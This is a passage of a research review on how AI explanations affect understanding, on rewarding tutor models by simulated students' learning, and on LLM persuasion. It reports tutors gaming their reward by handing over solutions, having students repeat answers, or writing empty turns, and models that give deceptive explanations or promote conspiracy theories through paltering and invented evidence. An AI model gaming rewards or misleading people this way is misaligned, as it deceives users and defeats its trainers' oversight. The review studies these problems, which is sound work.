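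*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a user study on fact-checking that also suggests that checking explanations matters. Explanations did not make people rely too much on the model compared with no explanation, and many participants used the evidence provided to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

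### Explanations for right and wrong answers

A listener who cannot check an explanation has to judge it by how it sounds. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) studied this with 15 questions about personal finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn more than passive ones after fees. Some participants answered the questions and recorded a voice message explaining each answer, for a total of more than 6,900 explanations. These speakers were more likely to earn a bonus if their listeners answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. Other participants answered the questions themselves, learned a speaker's answer with or without the recording, and could then change their own answers.

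| Situation | Switched after learning only the answer | Switched after also hearing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The listener was wrong and the speaker was right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| The listener was right and the speaker was wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped right answers spread but did nothing to stop wrong ones. People who already knew the right answer switched to a wrong one about as often as if they had heard no reasons, even though 51% of the explanations they heard for wrong answers rested on a fallacy and fewer than 5% gave a sound argument.

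Graeber and colleagues then asked why explanations for right answers were more convincing. Differences in the quality of the arguments accounted for at most a quarter of the effect. About 60% came from richness, their term for how detailed, well organised and nuanced an explanation was, as rated by GPT-4. In this experiment, people who knew the answer tended to give richer explanations, so listeners swayed by richness usually ended up with the right answer. Graeber and colleagues note that the link between richness and truth might weaken or even reverse when speakers have a reason to persuade, citing political conspiracy theories as an example of rich explanations for false claims.

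A language model can produce a detailed, well-organised explanation for either side, so these qualities are a much worse guide to truth when the explanation comes from a model. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had GPT-3 justify both the right and the wrong verdict on news headlines and trivia. The two sets of explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw reasons for it.

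A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding false reasons moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, respectively. False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

That last comparison deserves less weight, partly because Danry and colleagues had not registered it in advance. They also measured how far each rating moved in either direction, and a person who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. If most people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, false explanations had more room to change ratings than true ones. The comparison between false verdicts with and without reasons does not have this problem.

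The labels may also contain mistakes. Danry and colleagues list the trivia claim that a plane's black box is black as true and treat the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The main results come from headlines, so this error would not affect them.

False explanations were less effective at promoting false headlines when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, so participants paid some attention to the reasoning. But people who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against false explanations. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a false explanation.

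### The feeling of understanding

Self-ratings are the easiest way to measure understanding, and many researchers use them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people who had a language model's explanation of a technical chart rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. Trust seemed to rise because people felt they understood. These ratings do not show whether anyone could read the chart better.

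According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that users who had read explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants overestimated how well they understood helicopters and bicycles, and became much less confident when they had to explain these objects in detail.

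When people try to explain something and then rate their understanding of it lower, part of the drop is probably a general loss of confidence, so the drop is an imperfect measure of how well they understand that thing. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, used ChatGPT to grade how well people had explained each item. Their ratings fell further when they had overestimated themselves more, but only for the items they had tried to explain.

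In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach and his co-authors reported that people who had to explain in detail how a policy worked felt they understood it less and then held more moderate views. Listing reasons for their position did not have these effects. However, FORRT's database of replications lists two attempts to repeat the study, both unsuccessful. In the earlier one, Crawford and Ruscio found that people again felt they understood less, but explaining the policy had no significant effect on how extreme their positions were. In the later one, according to FORRT, Walker and colleagues found that positions were more extreme when people spelled out their understanding.

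In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, a master's thesis at MIT, Humiston (2023) tested whether people who have just discovered how little they know about a policy are more open to someone else's argument about it. Some participants tried to explain a policy before reading a persuasive argument about it, and others did not. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but those who had explained the policy changed their position less than those who had not.

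The result comes from a single experiment, and the reason for it is unclear. People who have put a policy into their own words may become attached to their version of it. If the result replicates, a tutor who helps learners see the gaps in their knowledge may make them harder to persuade. That would be a drawback under a target-belief objective but not under a comprehension objective.

### Choosing a measure for comprehension

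Developers who wanted to reward a model for comprehension could use any of these measures, but listeners can score well on each of them without understanding:

| Measure | How a listener can score well without understanding | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Always guess the commonest answer, or learn one rule of thumb | Use unfamiliar cases in which the rule of thumb fails |
| Task accuracy | Follow a system that is usually right | Test her later without the system |
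| Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice | Go by how confident the system sounds | Give right and wrong advice in the same tone |
| Self-rated understanding | Read something fluent | Ask her to explain it before she rates herself |

Asking people to predict a program's verdicts is the best candidate for measuring understanding because prediction doesn't require agreement. A loan officer who thinks a lending program is unfair to people without jobs can predict its verdicts perfectly and still overrule half of them. She would score lower on measures of task accuracy and reliance whenever she overruled a verdict that turned out to be right, even though she understood the program. Those measures are useful for a different purpose, finding out whether advice helps people.

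Someone can predict a program's verdicts without understanding them. An officer who has worked with the program for years may guess its verdicts from habit, without being able to say how one fact about an applicant changes the importance of another. Asking her to explain would help expose this, but someone has to grade her answer, and she could repeat an explanation she had just read. The question about changed facts in Martens and colleagues' survey is harder to answer by repetition, as long as the explanation's writer doesn't know in advance which facts will change.

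## Training a model on what its listener learns

To train a model for comprehension, developers can test the listener after each lesson and use the result as the reward. As with training for persuasion, this takes too many conversations to hold with people. One typical run involves about 25,600 conversations, each followed by 16 attempts at a test problem. Researchers therefore use a language model as a simulated student.

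### One training loop, step by step

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, describe such a loop for mathematics tutors. Their method, developed at ETH Zurich and called Eduardo, works like this:

1. The researchers take a problem and a variant that needs the same method. In one pair, the tutor helps with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the student later has to find the same sum for 34,034.
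2. Before any teaching, the student, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, attempts the variant 16 times. It succeeds 3 times, or 19%.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to about ten turns each. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the official solution.
4. The researchers replace everything the tutor wrote with the word "hidden", which leaves the student only its own half of the conversation. The student then attempts the variant 16 more times.
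5. The reward is the rise in the student's success rate, as a share of the rise that was possible.
6. The tutor holds 16 conversations about each problem, and training makes the responses from the best-rewarded ones more likely.

The formula for step 5 is

reward = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the student now solves the variant in 8 of 16 attempts, the reward is (0.50 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.38. Dividing by the room for improvement puts gains on hard and easy problems on the same scale. If the success rate falls, the reward is the size of the fall as a negative number. Long-winded tutors also lose part of any positive reward.

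The student model itself never changes, so its "learning" is whatever its own notes enable it to do. Its mistakes are Llama's own, since nobody tells it to act confused, and the tutor has to work out what they are from what the student writes.

### When the reward favours telling

A tutor who gives too little help leaves the student stuck, and one who gives too much does the student's work. The education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this the assistance dilemma.

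A simple learning reward can push a tutor towards giving too much help. The learning reward for an earlier system, TutorRL, came from testing the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. A tutor that writes "the answer is 53" scores very well on this test, because the student can copy the answer. TutorRL's training added a penalty for giving answers away, which then had to be balanced against the learning reward. When Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL, it still gave away the solution in 83% of conversations.

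Macina and colleagues propose three conditions for a reward that favours teaching:

- Transfer: the student has to solve a problem that it has not discussed with the tutor.
- Student's notes only: the student cannot look back at the tutor's words during the test.
- A cost for telling: the reward is −0.2, whatever the student learned, if a judge model finds that the tutor handed over the solution or got the mathematics wrong.

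The judge counts even a question as telling the student the solution if the question does the key step before the student has tried anything.

The penalty for telling was essential. Macina and colleagues trained one small tutor with all three conditions and another without the penalty. The student's average gain was almost the same, 0.25 with the penalty and 0.23 without, but the tutor trained without it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the other. Hiding the tutor's words had made telling less useful but not harmful, and reinforcement learning does not remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward.

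Tutors also found loopholes during development. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's own notes. Others wrote turns with no content and collected the reward for progress the student made alone.

A student who is told a method and can then use it on a new problem has passed a comprehension test, so it is fair to ask what is wrong with telling. The case for holding back comes from research showing that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they read. This difference doesn't appear with Llama, the simulated student, because it doesn't forget its notes between the lesson and the test. Macina and colleagues therefore had to build the preference for holding back into the reward.

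### What the trained tutors did

The researchers used the same training method for four models, ranging from 4 to 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The table gives figures before and after training. The last column comes from a scoring model that compared each tutor's reply with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a real conversation.

| Parameters | Student's average gain | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution | Replies rated above the human teacher's |
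|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.10 → 0.25 | 17% → 31% | 30% → 78% |
| 9 billion | 0.22 → 0.25 | 23% → 25% | 38% → 82% |
| 14 billion | 0.19 → 0.21 | 98% → 32% | 70% → 71% |
| 27 billion | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% |

The smallest model's "before" figures are unreliable because 70% of its replies reached the student empty. On a second collection of real conversations, the largest model scored slightly lower after training (82%) than before (84%).

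The student's gain is a poor measure of a tutor's quality. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 98% of conversations, yet its student gained nearly as much as after training. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts, and they base their claims about teaching on separate benchmarks.

On one of these benchmarks, changing the prompt nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.8's score without any training. With an ordinary prompt, Claude scored 0.48 out of 1 for pushing students to reason rigorously, and the trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.44. When the prompt included the marking criteria, Claude rose to 0.92 and the trained model only to 0.67.

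Training also changed how the largest model taught. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of its teaching moves, and requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9% to 22%. Explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. In one lesson, the student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model explained that one sequence adds 2 each time and the other doubles, while the trained model asked the student what the key difference was. A tutor rewarded for comprehension may therefore explain very little, at least when the reward also penalises telling.

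The trained model never asked the student to work independently, because each conversation covers a single problem and independent work helps only over several. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of its moves, because the reward does not favor encouraging a student or building rapport. Macina and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding other goals to the reward.

### Other ways to reward a teacher

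Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to make the simulated student more like a real one by training models on records of what students had done, including the moves of chess players on the website Lichess. They wanted each simulator to make the same mistakes as its student and to improve when a tutor gives advice. In chess, their simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time and switched to the right move after advice 91% of the time. GPT-5.4, instructed to imitate the same players, scored 23% and 72%.

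The researchers then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor sees a position in which a real player went wrong and writes advice. The simulator chooses a new move, and the chess program Stockfish measures how much it improves on the player's move. Two smaller scorers reduce the reward if the advice misdescribes the board or departs from the intended teaching style.

Competitive players rated the advice and found no misleading errors in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 75.7% before reinforcement learning and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. These results do not show that the simulator caused the improvement, because only the StudentSim reward included the two extra scorers, one of which checks for errors of this kind. The simulator is also given the advice before it chooses a new move in the same position, so the tutor can earn the reward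 by naming the best move, unless the intended style rules it out.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the tutor's conduct. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it on eight criteria, including accuracy, withholding the answer, adapting to the student and emotional support. A conversation that stops before the lesson is complete scores zero. The judge considers how much the simulated student knows at each stage, but the reward does not include a test of the student afterwards.

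After training, the tutor's average score from a separate judge rose from 69 to 84 out of 100. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained version 66% of the time, counting a tie as half. They preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

A judge can reward encouragement, which Macina and colleagues' test cannot. But it can also reward a conversation that looks like good teaching and doesn't help the student. The PEARL judge agreed with teachers about which conversation was better in 82% of 300 pairs, though teachers' opinions of a lesson don't measure what the student learned.

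Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a model to teach other models. The teacher receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. Its reward is

reward = S − λ × K

S measures the probability the student model gives to the known solution after reading the explanation. K measures how much less probable the explanation's steps are for the student, given only the question, than for the teacher, which is also given the solution. λ sets the weight of K. Without K, the teacher could raise S by repeating the solution.

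Cetin and colleagues, at the company Sakana AI, trained new models on the finished explanations, so these students do change, unlike Llama in the Eduardo loop. The students then had to solve hard problems alone. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5% across three tests, compared with 46.6% after training on explanations from DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, and 39.2% with no such training. Explanations with higher rewards generally produced better students, which is good evidence that this reward tracks what a model can learn from a text.

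| Research | Student during training | What earns the reward | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macina and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | Solving a new problem without the tutor's words | Nothing new |
| Yang and colleagues | A model trained on real players' moves | A better move in the same position | Chess players rated the advice |
| Chang and colleagues | A model with adjustable knowledge and habits | A judge's scores on eight criteria | Teachers compared conversations |
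| Cetin and colleagues | A small model | Finding the known solution probable | Nothing |

### Whether the tutor considers what the learner knows

A good tutor needs some idea of what the learner is missing. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested whether language models choose what to teach based on what the learner is missing. In their game, a learner walks down a network of points, collecting a reward at each one, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and can reveal one connection.

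In one example, the learner collects 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. Her second stop also had a connection to a point worth 3. She would have taken that connection if she had known about it, so she must not know about it, and revealing it raises her total to 6. With less effort, a teacher could ignore her route and reveal whichever connection joins the most valuable points.

The researchers compared the choices of 12 language models with several mathematical models of teaching. Most of the language models best matched an ideal teacher, which uses Bayes' rule to infer what the learner probably does not know. Human teachers varied more, and some used a simpler rule.

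Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit does not prove that a language model represents the learner's knowledge, since a well-trained rule of thumb could produce the same choices. They also asked the models to first mark three connections that the learner probably did not know, and then choose one to teach. The models marked sensible connections, but their teaching did not reliably improve, although the same exercise had helped human teachers.

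This seems to conflict with Moore and colleagues' finding that o3 won no more often than chance when it had to find out what a listener knew. But in the network game, the teacher gets evidence of what the learner knows from the learner's route, whereas o3 had to ask for it and rarely did. Language models may be better at using evidence about a learner than at looking for it. Eduardo's training encourages looking for it, since a tutor that asks the student to explain an answer also finds out how the student is thinking.

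### Whether simulated students behave like real ones

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, developers may reward a tutor for the wrong thing without noticing.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports research in which telling a model to be a weak student lowered its scores but did not reliably lead it to make the mistakes that learners make. Researchers also seldom check whether simulated students' abilities match those of real ones, according to *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025). *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state explicitly what the simulated student knows and how it learns, as Chang and colleagues do. Even so, human experts could tell the PEARL student's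 replies from real pupils' 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Simulated students may also become more cooperative as a conversation goes on. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a simulated student with severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who gradually becomes more focused and compliant. This happens because the underlying model drifts back towards the organised, helpful replies its developers trained it to produce, not because the student has learned anything.

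The most important difference between simulated and real students may be that simulated ones always answer. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, for two years in 18 middle schools. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The reward for Eduardo's tutors depends entirely on what the student writes, so a pupil who types "ok" would provide little basis for it.

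### Trials with people

None of the four groups who trained teachers measured whether people learned more from them, so it is unknown whether these systems' gains with simulated students carry over to people. Trials of other AI tutors give some indirect evidence.

Asher and colleagues recruited 400 American adults who could not set up a simple equation about fencing. Participants practised on three problems, including writing an equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, and another also read a standard explanation. A third group read the standard explanation and, if they had made a mistake, an explanation of that mistake written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last group talked to the same model, which was told to withhold the answer and guide them with questions.

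On test questions like those they had practised, the group that answered questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups that read explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group did better than about 59% of the people who read explanations. Personal explanations were no better than standard ones, and neither kind reliably beat just seeing the right answer. The questioning took nearly twice as long, but participants found it more interesting and less frustrating. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questioning would not improve learning, so wishful analysis is a less likely explanation of the result.

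This supports the direction of Eduardo's training, which pushed its tutors to explain less and ask more. However, the tutor in the trial only followed a prompt. The participants also took the test in the same session of about 20 minutes, so the trial does not show how much they remembered later.

Other results are less encouraging. Khanmigo raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as practising on Khan Academy without it. An analysis of 36 studies of human tutoring found an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), also summarised by Asher and colleagues, high-school students who used an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice learned less than students who practised with a textbook and notes. Making the chatbot give hints removed the harm, but its users still learned no more than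 the textbook group.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring on material from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. One AI tutor produced gains statistically equivalent to those from an expert human tutor, at a far lower cost. With so many AI tutors compared, luck may have helped the one that came out best.

Some researchers avoid the problem of simulation by training a system on data from real learners. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pilot that collected such data from 52 students for a system that chooses each student's next problem. Adak and colleagues report that in a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues, students taught with this kind of reinforcement learning did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed sequence of problems. This is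 the best evidence here that a reward based on learners' progress can help people, although it concerns the order of the exercises and not what the tutor said about them.

Good evidence about learning is scarce across the field. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that only 34 reported any result for a learner or a task.

### Which objective these rewards serve

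Macina and colleagues come closest to a comprehension objective because their reward depends on what the student can do with a new case. But in mathematics the answer key matches the truth, so a tutor with an accurate-belief objective would earn almost the same rewards. Chang and colleagues' reward fits none of the three objectives because it scores the tutor instead of the listener.

The two systems would behave differently if someone supplied a false answer. Yang and colleagues' tutor would gain nothing by arguing for a bad move, because Stockfish judges the move independently. This makes its reward close to an accurate-belief objective. Cetin and colleagues' teacher would get a higher reward the more probable the student found the false solution, as long as the steps looked natural. Its reward is therefore a target-belief objective, much like the teacher's equation in Shafto and colleagues'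 model, and the target is true only because the chosen problems come with correct solutions.

In Eduardo's case, the outcome would depend on how the test was worded. The developers could ask where Mars should appear according to Ptolemy and mark the answer by his system. The judge now penalises false statements by the tutor, so they would also have to change it to check whether the tutor described the theory correctly.

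None of these researchers trained or tested a tutor on material that learners resist. The training used mathematics, chess and computer code, and the trials with people used equations, school mathematics and GRE questions. Few people reject the answer to a mathematics problem once they understand it, so the results don't show whether such a tutor could teach natural selection to a creationist.

Developers would also need to redesign the simulated students. Macina and colleagues tell theirs to cooperate because the teacher "has more experience in math than you". Yang and colleagues count a simulator as responsive only if it ends up giving the correct answer, so one that followed the advice and still disagreed would score as a failure. To train a tutor for resistant learners, developers would need a simulated student that can explain natural selection correctly and still reject it, as some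 of Lawson and Worsnop's pupils did. They would also have to check it against such pupils, because a simulated creationist that grew more agreeable with every turn would reward the tutor for keeping the conversation going.

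## What a model trained only for comprehension would lose

Suppose developers built realistic simulated students for every subject, including those where people resist the answer, and used them to train a general-purpose assistant only for comprehension. After each conversation, whether about algebra, vaccines or religion, the simulated student would take a test written by someone other than the assistant. The assistant's reward would be the student's score, whether or not the student accepted the explanation.

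Nobody has built this comprehension-only model, so we can only work out from the reward how it would behave.

### A patient with a cold

Nina has a cold and some antibiotics left over from last winter. She took them for a cold then and felt better in three days, so she is about 80% sure that antibiotics cure colds. She tells a chat assistant this and asks how the tablets work. Viruses cause colds, antibiotics act on bacteria, and most colds clear up by themselves in a week or so.

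For each objective, the table gives an answer that would score well, assuming a health service has chosen "antibiotics don't cure colds" as the target belief.

| Objective | Favoured answer |
|---|---|
| Target belief | "They won't cure your cold. Every doctor will tell you the same, and taking them when you don't need them can make you ill." |
| Accurate belief | "They won't help, because a virus causes a cold and antibiotics act only on bacteria. You probably got better last time because colds pass. Bacteria sometimes infect the sinuses or lungs after a cold, and then antibiotics can help, so see a doctor if you improve and then get worse." |
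| Comprehension | "Many antibiotics stop bacteria from building the wall around their cells. Viruses have no such wall, and they multiply inside your own cells. Doctors hold that a virus causes a cold. If they are right, what would the tablets do to yours?" |

The target-belief answer leaves out the sinuses because mentioning them might lead Nina to decide that she is an exception. If a website selling antibiotics had chosen the opposite target belief, the model could have told her, truthfully, that three days is a quick recovery.

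Suppose Nina answers the question in the last row correctly. She says the tablets would do nothing if the doctors are right, but that they worked for her. A comprehension-only model would stop there, because she can apply the doctors' account and would get full marks. But her confidence in the tablets may have dropped only from 80% to 70%, so she gives the truth a probability of 30%. A model with an accurate-belief objective could still gain a lot by continuing. It might ask how she would tell whether the tablets had cured a cold or it was ending anyway.

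The answer aimed only at comprehension works well for most patients, because they would draw the conclusion themselves. It is not enough for Nina, who understands the explanation but keeps her own view and takes the tablets that evening.

### Behaviour that would earn nothing

Any prediction that the model would lose some behaviour depends on three claims:

1. The behaviour changes what listeners believe, feel or do, but not what they can state, apply or predict.
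2. The model therefore earns as much without it.
3. Training weakens behaviour that earns nothing, or never develops it.

The third claim is the shakiest. Reinforcement learning tends not to change a habit that doesn't reduce the reward, so an assistant that already warned and corrected people might go on doing so. But many developers penalise long answers, so each extra warning would reduce the reward. It is safer to predict that the model would lose its incentive for these behaviours than that they would all disappear.

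A model trained only for comprehension would still sometimes tell people they are wrong. A misconception can stop someone from understanding an account, and refutation texts raise test scores by naming the mistake. The model would therefore learn to point out that the doctors' account of antibiotics differs from Nina's, because she understands the difference only once she can state both accounts and say where they conflict. Also telling her that her own account is mistaken would affect her opinion of antibiotics but not her test score.

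Nina might then ask which account is true. The comprehension score doesn't depend on which one is, so the model could answer "the doctors'", "yours" or "that's for you to decide" and earn the same reward. This is probably the most serious loss, since people often ask assistants such questions. Developers could reduce this loss by adding a test question about which account doctors accept. That would be enough for patients who trust doctors, but it would not help when experts disagree or when the patient disputes the experts' view.

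The model would also get no reward for conveying how confident people should be in a claim. Trials of zinc lozenges for colds have had mixed results. The model could still explain the theory behind zinc as clearly as it explains antibiotics, and Nina could get full marks on both without learning that the account of antibiotics is close to certain and the account of zinc is not. Graeber and colleagues found that listeners tend to take a detailed, well-organised explanation as a sign that the speaker is right, so a clear account of zinc might make her more confident than the evidence warrants.

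Warnings and advice are meant to affect what people do. If Nina mentioned that penicillin had once given her a rash, a good doctor would stop explaining cell walls and tell her not to touch the tablets until someone had checked what they were. A test on how antibiotics work would not include a question about her rash. Developers could add questions on allergies, but they would have to foresee each danger. Advice also depends on what a person wants, which a comprehension test doesn't cover.

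A model trained only for comprehension would lose only some of its ability to motivate learners, because a bored learner stops replying and does badly on the test. The model would learn to give as much encouragement as real learners need to finish. Simulated students always reply, so Macina and colleagues' tutors had no such reason to encourage them. But the model would get no reward for motivation that lasts beyond the test. People with tuberculosis, for example, have to take tablets for months, long after they feel well. The model would be rewarded for teaching a patient who could explain exactly why, even if that patient stopped taking the tablets in the sixth week.

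### What it would keep

A model trained only for comprehension could still explain a false doctrine well, and might do so better than a model trained to produce accurate beliefs. Homeopaths hold that a substance that causes symptoms in healthy people can cure the same symptoms in the sick, and that diluting it makes it stronger. If Nina understood this, she could predict that a homeopath might treat her streaming eyes with a remedy made from onions. But a clear and sympathetic explanation may also make some listeners slightly more inclined to believe in homeopathy. That would reduce the reward of a model trained to produce accurate beliefs, so it might learn to explain false doctrines superficially or to interrupt its explanations with rebuttals.

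A model trained only for comprehension would do best by describing a doctrine fully, as its followers understand it, the way a historian teaches Ptolemy. People on both sides of a religious or political dispute could use it to learn what their opponents think. It would also leave people alone once they understood, whereas a model trained to persuade would keep trying to change their minds. But its training would count a listener who came away believing in homeopathy as no worse a result than one who did not.

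### If the evidence changes minds by itself

These losses would matter less if people who understood the evidence usually came to believe what it supports. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought facts could do little to change these beliefs because they meet psychological needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each of them evidence tailored to what they believed. Belief fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later.

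A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested which parts of the conversation mattered, using eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4 and 1,297 participants. Belief still fell when participants were told that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when GPT-4 offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when GPT-4 had to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the evidence and reasoning.

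So facts alone can change minds, even on subjects where people resist changing them. But in these experiments, the researchers had decided that the conspiracy theory should be rebutted and told GPT-4 to do it. If a user asked about the theory that NASA faked the moon landings, a model trained only for comprehension could earn a full reward by explaining what believers think, without mentioning the evidence against it. The experiments also measured belief, not understanding, so they don't show that people changed their minds because they understood the evidence better.

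The effect is also limited, since most participants in the original study still believed their theory afterwards, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* pointed out. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told the magazine that the longings behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry.

It also matters which facts a speaker chooses. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) asked people which belief was central to their attitude on an issue, then gave them a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant one. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, but arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more and for longer. Nina's central belief is that the tablets worked last winter. An explanation of cell walls doesn't address it, and the comprehension-only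 model has no reason to look for that belief unless it gets in the way of her understanding.

### Evidence for a false conclusion

A stricter test is whether facts move people towards the truth even when the speaker argues against it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for it or against it. In fact-checking, 91% of these theories were rated false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

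| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. With the instruction, its arguments for the theories were almost two thirds less effective, while its arguments against them stayed about as strong. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory. In many of these, it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

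In the other 85%, GPT-4o did argue for the theory. It made few false claims but still had 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as McKenna's slanted historian does. A speaker can also palter by putting two facts side by side so that listeners infer a link between them.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade mainly with evidence, arguing that persuaders then have to work with the facts and that people will stop trusting models that mislead them. The conspiracy experiments partly support him. After GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argued for a conspiracy theory and participants then heard a correction, their belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below its starting level. But the researchers told participants straight away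 that the AI had misled them, which a dishonest speaker outside a laboratory would not do.

Accurate evidence gives the truth some advantage, but choosing which evidence to present can cancel much of it. Training a model for comprehension would benefit from this advantage only if the test covered the evidence on both sides.

### Putting the mistake on the test

Developers could write such a test. They might ask Nina why feeling better after three days doesn't show that the tablets worked, and how strong the evidence is for zinc. To earn its reward, the model would then have to explain why her reasoning fails and teach her to tell strong evidence from weak. This would restore much of what the simple version loses.

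It would also bring truth into the objective, because anyone who writes a test asking why an idea fails must already have decided that it does. The test would still fall short of an accurate-belief objective, because Nina could explain why doctors dismiss her three days and still trust the tablets herself.

Developers could avoid taking sides by asking for the best objection to every account, including the doctors'. That works well for disputes between serious rivals. With antibiotics and colds, it would make Nina practise arguments for a treatment that doesn't work, and she might conclude that the two sides are evenly matched. So the test-writer has to decide which mistakes to ask for objections to, and has to think of them in advance. Even then, the model would get no reward for warning Nina about her rash or getting her to leave the tablets in the cupboard.

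### Persuasion on request

A model that explains well could still persuade if asked. It could organise facts for a listener, and conversations with more factual claims tend to be more persuasive. Standard GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant, tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which researchers told it to.

In a fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors let four later models invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points.

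So training for comprehension might lose less than the argument from the reward suggests, because a doctor could ask the model to talk Nina out of taking the tablets. It would also be a poor safeguard, because the website selling antibiotics could ask for the opposite. An instruction or a disposition to stick to the truth made GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a comprehension reward supplies neither.

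Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help, which might teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model never rewarded for saying what is true might similarly become evasive in general, though nobody has tested this.

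### Who decides what is true

An accurate-belief objective would restore much of what the comprehension-only model loses. To keep it from becoming brainwashing, developers could allow only evidence and argument, and have a judge model penalise anything else. They could then score the listener's belief by

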